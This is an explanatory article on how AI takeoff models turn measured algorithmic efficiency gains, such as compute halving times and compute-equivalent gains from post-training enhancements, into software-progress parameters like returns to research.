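# How takeoff models turn measured AI efficiency gains into software-progress parameters

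## From an efficiency doubling time to a growth-model parameter

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a takeoff model by Tom Davidson that estimates the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts later, when AI already does all AI research, and simulates what follows. Both models rest on a feedback loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI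 systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

AI improves through more computing hardware ("compute") and through better software, which includes algorithms, data, code and research processes. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use a software advance in its own research almost at once, while better hardware usually waits on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A fast feedback loop would therefore run mainly through software. Forethought holds compute constant in its model, so only software can improve. Any model of this kind needs a measure of how good AI software is and a rate at which that measure grows.

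Most of the evidence on the second number has the form "the same result with half the compute". Suppose a developer uses 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model to a certain test score. A year later, a rival using the same chips but newer algorithms reaches that score with half as many operations. Training efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, has doubled.

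In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and year of publication. The formula treats a later publication year as equivalent to multiplying both size and data. The strength of this effect implies that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a wide margin of error.

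### The arithmetic of growth rates

Studies and models quote such a rate in four ways. If T is the doubling time in years, then:

- yearly factor = 2^(1/T)
- continuous growth rate = ln 2 / T, or about 0.69 / T
- orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) a year = log₁₀ 2 / T, or about 0.30 / T

In a hypothetical case where efficiency doubles every 12 months, the yearly growth factor is 2 and the continuous growth rate is 0.69 (69% a year). Efficiency rises by 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so a tenfold gain takes a little over three years.

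| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Continuous growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 277% | 1.20 |
| 6 months | 4 | 139% | 0.60 |
| 12 months | 2 | 69% | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 35% | 0.15 |

A quantity that grows by 100% from one January to the next has a continuous growth rate of 69%. The continuous rate is the g in e^(gt), the rate at which growth compounds from moment to moment, and Open Philanthropy's report gives all its growth rates in this form. Mixing annual and continuous rates causes errors. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) converts 140% annual growth in laboratory headcount to a continuous rate of 0.88, the natural logarithm of 2.4, for use in a growth equation.

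Continuous rates have the advantage that they add up when the underlying quantities multiply. This matters for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the software level S, a model's single number for the quality of AI algorithms. Modellers state it relative to the algorithms of a reference year. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, one operation spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The report splits the physical part into operations per dollar and dollars spent, which gives

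growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of operations per dollar + growth of dollars spent

If S doubles every 12 months (69%) and physical compute every 6 months (139%), effective compute grows at 208% a year and doubles every 4 months.

### The law of motion

A measured doubling time describes the past. To project S forward, a modeller also needs a rule for how S responds when the research effort behind it changes, and the models take that rule from the economics of innovation. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. For software it reads

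dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

On the left is the speed at which the software level rises. R is the research input: whatever the modeller holds to drive software progress, such as researchers or money. The constant a fixes the scale and drops out of most of what follows. The exponents are easier to read after dividing both sides by S, which turns the left side into the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S = a R^λ S^(−β)

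λ (lambda) measures how much is lost when researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice the research input gives twice the pace. At λ = 0.6 it gives only about 1.5 times the pace, since 2^0.6 is 1.52, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 0.3, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate that a given research team can sustain by about a fifth. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. Nobody can make those discoveries a second time. If β is above zero and research input stays flat, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.

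### Returns to research as a ratio of two growth rates

Suppose research input has grown at a constant rate for a long time. Software growth then settles at a constant rate too. If S ran ahead, the S^(−β) term would drag its growth down; if S fell behind, rising research input would pull its growth back up. On this steady path the growth rate of S does not change, so neither does its logarithm:

ln(growth rate of S) = ln a + λ ln R − β ln S

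Differentiating with respect to time gives zero on the left, and the constant disappears:

0 = λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of S)

Rearranged, this is the formula that turns a doubling time into a model parameter:

r = λ/β = (growth of S) / (growth of R)

The ratio r is the returns to software research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this way of estimating r the naive method and recommend it only for rough work. They give an example from outside AI. From 1948 to 2014, the productivity of the United States economy grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27.

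In the invented example, efficiency doubles every 12 months, a growth rate of 69%. If research input grows at 35% a year, doubling about every two years, then r = 0.69/0.35, or about 2, so software doubles twice in the time that research input doubles once. With the same efficiency measurement, r would be about 3.5 if research input grew at 20% a year, and about 1 if it grew at 70%. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collects run from about 0.8 to 4, so three plausible-looking guesses about research input produce values of r that span most of that range.

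When AI takes over the research, r = 1 is the threshold between software progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. If the software level determines how much research labour the AI systems supply, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). As S rises, this rate increases if λ is larger than β (r above 1), stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Tadepalli argues that r above 1 is still not enough if some research tasks still need people, because those tasks hold back the rest unless AI learns to do them quickly enough.

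The ratio does not determine λ and β separately. A pair with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 gives r = 2, as does a pair with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and on a steady path the two fit the past equally well. Their predictions differ when research input jumps. A sudden tenfold increase makes software progress ten times faster under the first pair and about three times faster under the second. Data can seldom show which pair is right. In the American series, research input and productivity move together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that Erdil and colleagues estimate 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three would. Takeoff modellers therefore tend to take r from growth rates and choose λ by judgement.

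A more basic worry is that any two growth rates have a ratio, whether or not one quantity drives the other. Erdil and colleagues tested for a link in the same American data and could not reject, at the usual level of significance, the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research input as measured has no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes in the link needs other reasons for it. For AI software, it is hard to doubt that more researchers bring faster progress, but the estimated size of the effect comes largely from the assumed equation.

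### Yearly and cumulative input

R is a flow, the research done per year. Many statements of r refer instead to a stock, all the research done so far: Forethought explains its version as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The link comes from adding up the law of motion over time. Between two dates t₁ and t₂,

S(t₂)^β − S(t₁)^β = aβ × (the sum of R^λ over the period)

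With λ = 1, the right-hand side is proportional to cumulative research input. Once S is far above its starting level, S^β is roughly proportional to that total, so each doubling of the total produces r = 1/β doublings of S. If annual research input has long grown at a steady 35% a year, cumulative input also grows at 35% a year, so a modeller can use either measure.

When growth in annual spending changes, growth in cumulative spending can take years to catch up. Open Philanthropy's report describes a case from hardware research in which growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%. Growth in cumulative spending passes 10% only after about eight years, because the existing stock is large compared with each year's spending.

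The lag can distort an estimate of r. In the invented example, the true r is 2 and λ = 1. If the growth of yearly input jumps from 35% to 70%, then one year later cumulative input is growing at about 47%, and software at twice that, 94%. Dividing 94% by the 70% growth in yearly input gives an estimate of 1.3. A year later, the same calculation gives 1.6. The estimate returns to 2 only as the input accumulated before the jump becomes a negligible share of the total.

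This is a concern for AI because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have surged since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Tadepalli estimates their growth rate at about 0.86 a year, and his formula assumes constant growth over the period measured. If hiring was much slower before the surge, dividing by the recent rate will tend to understate r. A related mistake is to take the efficiency rate from one decade and the hiring rate from another. Erdil and colleagues find that the naive method works reasonably well away from a steady path if inputs keep rising and λ is fairly large, but can mislead when λ is small.

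### Three choices behind each value of r

Two modellers can derive different parameters from the same halving of training compute, because turning that measurement into a model parameter involves three choices.

One choice is the unit of S. Tadepalli notes that the technology level has no natural units. Multiplying S by a constant doesn't affect its growth rate or r, but raising it to a power changes both. Suppose a modeller decides that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of S, because it also brings more capable models. Software growth in the example then rises from 69% to 139% a year and r from 2 to 4, with no new data. In Open Philanthropy's report, a doubling of software means that algorithms use physical compute twice as efficiently. For Forethought, it means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI in parallel. The threshold at r =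 1 applies directly only if S is measured in units of the research labour that AI supplies, because the argument for it assumed that R rises in proportion to S. A rate measured in units of training efficiency therefore has to be converted before its r can be compared with 1.

Modelers must also choose how to measure research input. Researchers, their wages, total spending and the compute used for experiments have all grown at different rates, and because the input's growth rate is the denominator of r, a faster-growing measure gives a lower r. They also have to decide how broadly to define the field. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and so gives a lower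 r. If experiments also need compute, counting only people attributes to them progress that came partly from the growing supply of chips.

The modeller must still choose which compute S multiplies. Developers use training compute to make a model and runtime compute to run it afterwards. Tadepalli argues that runtime compute determines the number of automated researchers, so he relies mainly on the fall in runtime compute needed for a fixed test score. Open Philanthropy's model multiplies both kinds of compute by a single software number. After two years of the invented 12-month doubling, S has risen fourfold. If S multiplies training compute alone, the developer can carry out a training run with four times as much effective compute on the same chips. If it multiplies runtime compute as well, those chips can also supply four times as much AI labour.

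## Falling cost of a fixed capability and rising capability at the frontier

The eight-month halving that Ho and colleagues estimated is a *fixed-capability cost decline*, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The *frontier capability gain* is how much software improves the best model, expressed as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Researchers call both "algorithmic progress" or "software progress", though they may proceed at different speeds.

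In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's test score with last year's software, and the largest training run, at 10^25 operations, produced a model that scores 60. This year a developer reaches 60 with only 10^24 operations, so the compute needed for that capability has fallen tenfold. That fall doesn't establish how much capability has risen at the frontier, which depends on what the new software can do with the full 10^25 operations.

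| Software | Score at 10^24 | Score at 10^25 | Fixed-capability cost decline | Frontier capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 50 | 60 | | |
| New, better at every scale | 60 | 70 | 10× | 10× |
| New, good mainly at imitation | 60 | 63 | 10× | 2× |

If the new software is better at every scale, the full run scores 70. Last year's software would have needed ten times the compute to reach that score, so a single multiplier describes both the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and the gain at the frontier. But the new software may be mostly a way of imitating the 60-point model, and no 70-point model exists to imitate. In that case, the full run might score only 63, which last year's software could have reached with twice the compute.

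A takeoff model needs the frontier capability gain, because the feedback loop depends on AI systems that do better research than their predecessors. A developer that already has last year's model gains nothing from being able to train it again with less compute. It does gain if the new version also takes less compute to run, because it can then run more copies, but that is a saving in runtime compute. Tadepalli's model separates the two effects, with one variable for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and another for its output per unit of runtime compute on those tasks. A fixed-capability measurement suits the second variable, provided it measures runtime compute.

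Most studies nevertheless measure the fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability, because this is much easier to observe. It takes a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model. Measuring the gain at the frontier would require knowing how well last year's methods would have done with more compute than anyone gave them. Modellers therefore use the fall in required compute as a stand-in for the frontier gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a performance threshold. It then multiplies the annual efficiency gain by the growth of physical training compute, about 4× a year, to get a "conservative" 10× a year for effective compute. The multiplication is valid only if the new software is better by the same factor at every scale.

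### What each estimate holds fixed

In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues held fixed a model's error at predicting the next word in two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Their formula, with simplified symbols, is

L = E + A/(N e^(ut))^m + B/(D e^(vt))^n

L is the prediction error, N the model's size, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, m and n are constants. Software progress multiplies size and data by factors that grow at rates u and v. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given error falls at the rate u + v. If that compute halves every eight months, u + v is 1.04 per year, which means efficiency grows 2.8× a year. The paper's 95% interval for the halving time, about 5 to 14 months, corresponds to efficiency growth of 5.3×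 to 1.8× a year.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this is false. He reports an argument by researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so the figure is best read as an estimate of past progress.

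Ho returned to the question the following year with a broader yardstick. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by fitting 1,324 scores from 38 tests. The authors come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys and b the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that share the same software and differ in compute. They had three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

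The same equation also gives the gain at the frontier. With compute held constant, capability rises by 0.297 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units by which the frontier advanced. Matching that gain with the old software would again take 6 times as much compute. The two quantities agree because the equation treats k as constant, which was assumed for lack of data to test it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 family gives a central estimate of 4× a year, the original Llama family 5× and Llama 3.1 20×, and the full range is about 1× to 50×. The result also depends on which models count as leading, because some developers reach the capability frontier by spending heavily on compute despite mediocre software. When *Rosetta Stone* follows the models with the highest b instead, its central estimate rises to 9×.

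*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates the fall in training compute more directly. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a capability index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of thresholds on the index, it finds the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to them. The weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60×, with weights the author chose by judgement. The median slope is 16× a year.

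The slopes vary widely. The MIRI post finds a fall of about 30,000× a year at 45 points on the index, but about 2× at 50 points, where only two models set the trend. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but the field's algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. A commenter objected that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The weighted average dropped to 44×, while the median, which is the more robust number, stayed at 16×. The author's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

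| Estimate | Models from | Held fixed | Fall in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction error on two text collections | about 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | Score on a scale built from 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Threshold on an index of ten benchmarks, with distilled models | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) |

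Publications from 2026 mostly reuse these figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. Ho's best guess, which includes gains made after pretraining, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving half the weight to runtime costs and half to training studies, and gets a continuous rate of 0.92, or 2.5× a year. Ho's and Tadepalli's estimates differ by a factor of four despite drawing on overlapping evidence, largely because they count different kinds of progress.

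### Why followers need less compute

A developer that wants to match an existing model can use that model to help train its own. In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Developers can also use a strong model to write training data for a weaker one.

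Part of the measured saving from distillation arises because studies normally count only the final model's own training run. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3, the recorded training compute for the capability falls by a factor of 33, although the total has risen to 103. Distillation also doesn't raise capability at the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to match that run's capability, but it doesn't provide a way to train a better model with another 10^25 operations. This is the imitation case from the invented example.

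Followers have other advantages. Once a company has demonstrated a capability, others know it is possible, and the company's methods may leak or be published. The pioneer may also have been inefficient, as the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3 suggests. In that case, a developer whose software was already better can catch up without discovering anything new.

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for these reasons, as far as public information allowed. The MIRI post calls the exclusion unprincipled, because followers will in practice have existing models to learn from. Distillation should count when estimating how soon a small group could train a dangerous model, but not when modelling takeoff, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. In practice, distilled models are hard to identify because developers rarely disclose their methods. Ho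 suspects that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model of its time, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. The *Rosetta Stone* estimates also change little when the distilled models are added back, so distillation alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 6× and 60×.

The frontier gain is not necessarily the smaller quantity. According to the MIRI post, if extra compute adds less and less capability at the frontier, a given improvement in capability there is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

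Measuring how much capability has risen at fixed compute comes closer to what a takeoff model needs. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of other GPT models to convert this improvement into compute gives a gain of 2–5× a year. If OpenAI used larger models to train gpt-oss-20b, some of this gain also comes from distillation.

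### Token prices

Companies sell access to language models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The price of a given capability has fallen faster than almost any estimate of training efficiency has risen. The MIRI post quotes Epoch AI's figures of 9×, 40× and 900× a year at three capability levels, and its own median for prices per token is 37×. Prices are public and training compute often isn't, so it is tempting to read the one from the other. But the price of getting a task done is a product of four things:

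price of a task = tokens used × operations per token × cost per operation × mark-up

The price of running a model at a fixed capability does not measure the compute needed to train it. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost per operation, by about 1.3× a year in the figures that Tadepalli uses, and competition reduces the mark-up. Developers can also lower the price by training a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in runtime compute takes roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute, in which case the price falls while training efficiency gets worse.

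Running costs can also rise while training efficiency improves. Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B-A3B beats its older model Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, on benchmarks. It took about a tenth of the training compute. But it is more expensive to use because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens before it answers.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year from algorithmic progress. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose 3× to 18× a year because those models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

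The remaining 3× is close to the 2024 pretraining estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares both with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It gets halving times of 8 months for the pretraining estimate, 7½ for the 3× figure and 6 for Amodei's guess. Tadepalli treats the match between the training and runtime figures as agreement, but it is weak confirmation because they measure different things. The training figure describes the compute needed to train models between 2012 and 2023, while the runtime figure describes the compute needed to run recent open models. Some of those models may need less compute to run because their developers used more to train them.

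### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Ho remarks that the two designs are not very different. One explanation is that a few inventions have become more valuable as training runs have grown.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of past efficiency gains. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the Transformer itself, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale, compared with the 21.7 times predicted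 by multiplying their separate effects. The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The reason is a difference in slope. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls with compute as C^(−p) under the old design and as C^(−q) under the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old design's compute exceeds the new design's for the same result:

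gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the gain is constant and one multiplier is enough. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. In the invented example, suppose the new software adds 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, and last year's software needs 3.2 times as much compute as the new software to reach 60 points. With the full 10^25 operations, the new software scores 67, and last year's software would need five times as much compute to match it. The frontier gain is then 5×, which is larger than the 3.2× cost decline at 60 points.

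Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and estimate an efficiency gain of 352× from the switch to Transformers, 3.7× from the later correction to the balance between model size and data, and 2.6× from all other changes. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20×, or about 1.3× a year.

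Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period, so an old invention could count as new progress every year. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers, modified to split the network into specialised parts. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate relative to them is zero.

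This is a problem for models such as Forethought's that hold compute constant, because gains that came from scaling up old inventions would stop. Tadepalli's pool includes one estimate of the scale-independent part alone, a continuous rate of 0.09 a year, which gives a doubling time of nearly eight years instead of eight months. But that rate is too pessimistic as a forecast for a fixed stock of chips, because a developer with 2023's hardware and LSTM software could have gained a factor of 352 by inventing the Transformer, without buying more chips. With a fixed stock, that factor would not grow further after the invention.

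The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from them across some five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made the gap between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the researchers acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers.

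*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether the slope has changed in published models by letting the effect of compute on a benchmark score differ between periods from late 2022 onwards. The effect is larger in every later period than in the first, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The estimates are so imprecise that the test could miss a sizeable change. The data also begin after the field had adopted Transformers, so a null result is compatible with the experiments, in which refinements to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope.

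A different reply is that much of the progress came from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to larger models and more data, with real algorithmic changes only beginning to matter more by the time of writing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025. They write that a naive reading of their small-scale result is that better data engineering accounts for most of the progress in pretraining up to 2024. Ho finds this explanation easier to reconcile with the past year, in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Better data could keep improving models on a fixed stock of chips, although its benefits may also depend on scale.

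Some developers already measure the gain at several scales. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam tested every proposed change to its training recipe on increasingly large models and calculated the compute-equivalent gain at each size. They adopted a change only if the gain held up reliably from one size to the next. Outside researchers mostly see finished models, so they have to infer how the gain changes with scale from a few model families or from experiments far below frontier scale.

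## Counting post-training improvements as extra training compute

The eight-month halving time comes from tests of how well language models predict the next word of a text. Much of what makes a deployed AI system useful has little effect on these tests. After pretraining, a developer may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. The developer may also give it tools such as a web browser, have it reason at length before it answers, or add scaffolding, which is software that splits a task into steps and passes information between copies of the model. Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude these post-training enhancements from their 2024 rate.

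A takeoff model has to include post-training improvements because the AI system that does the research is the finished one, with its fine-tuning and tools. But the evidence for these improvements comes in units such as percentage points on a mathematics test, and a modeller cannot add a ten-point gain to a halving time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute as the common unit. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount without the enhancement.

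### Measuring the gain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C that has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which an unenhanced model would also score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, because developers rarely train a whole series of models just for such a comparison. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They searched the papers that introduced each enhancement for a small enhanced model that beat a larger unenhanced one. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

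One of their cases is a method for mathematical word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. A version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters writes 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems. The researchers then fine-tune the same model into a "verifier" that predicts which solutions are correct. At roughly 200 tokens a solution, the verifier trains on 150 million tokens. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion, so the extra training adds about 0.05% to the original compute. For each new problem, the system writes 100 solutions and submits the one the verifier rates highest.

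With the verifier, the small model outscored a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the same problems. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26. However, the verifier increases the compute needed to run the small model, because writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so the large model uses about 26 times as much to write one solution as the small model does without the verifier. The small model with its verifier therefore takes nearly eight times as much compute to run as the large model.

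If unenhanced models of several sizes have been tested, a fitted curve can replace the lower bound. For example, the original verifier was trained only on whether final answers were right, while a later version was trained on human judgements of each reasoning step. This change raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute. This figure excludes the time people spent labelling 800,000 reasoning steps, which would be about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

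### The gains found in 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of those they could measure were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

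| Enhancement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | Prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Scaffolding | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | 80× |
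| Verifier | Choice of solution | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Minerva: carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | about 5 in science and engineering; over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT: human demonstrations and ratings | Data | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

These figures describe the models and methods of 2020 to 2023, and several are probably too high as measures of general usefulness, because people who publish an enhancement tend to test it where it helps. Extra pretraining compute helps with almost everything, so an enhancement that improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would is worth much less overall than that much compute.

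The estimated gain depends as much on the models compared as on the choice of test. The chain-of-thought figure comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the estimated gain from the prompt. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, on mostly less mathematical tasks, seven benchmarks showed gains between 1.2 and 2. An eighth produced no meaningful estimate because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one.

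When test scores rise only slowly with training compute, the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement can be absurdly large. If ten times the compute adds only 2 points to a score, an enhancement that adds 12 points has a gain of a million. For example, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for Minerva's fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues took such numbers as a sign that the curve was wrong. For many agents, the gain can't be calculated at all, because no bare language model can do the task, however much compute goes into its training.

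### Reasoning models

The largest change in post-training since that survey has been reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI released the first such "reasoning model", o1, in 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain the following year in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

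They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. They then calculated the gain by dividing that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain at its high-effort setting was about 9. Across several pairs of models and two further tests, both in mathematics, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

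Epoch AI says this gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is consistent with the 7.2× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer in 2024 (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), but not with the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues later extrapolated for 2023 training budgets.

Comparing Anthropic's models gives a rough split of the gain between training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", and Ho and Berg assume that it is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, training and longer thinking contribute about equally, or a little over 3× each for a total gain of 10×. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so part of the gain attributed to training also comes from longer answers. Extended thinking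 multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

A bias in the other direction makes the estimated gain too low. OpenAI's pretraining methods improved while its training runs grew, and the fitted curve attributes both effects to compute. The curve therefore overstates the effect of compute and reaches o1's score at too little compute. The model pairs are also guesses. For example, o3, a later reasoning model, may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

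As in 2023, the gain depends on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as high on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than their predecessors, and they barely improved at writing fiction or identifying where a photograph was taken. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AI research includes a lot of programming, but also judgements about which experiments are worth running, which are much harder to check. A single average over public benchmarks could be too low for programming and too high for choosing experiments.

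### From a single gain to a yearly rate

A compute-equivalent gain has no time dimension. To turn it into growth, a modeller has to decide how often gains of that size arrive. Suppose that post-training delivers a tenfold gain at regular intervals, on top of pretraining efficiency that doubles every eight months. Continuous growth rates add, so the combined doubling time follows directly:

| One tenfold gain every | Post-training growth per year | Combined doubling time |
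|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10× | 2.5 months |
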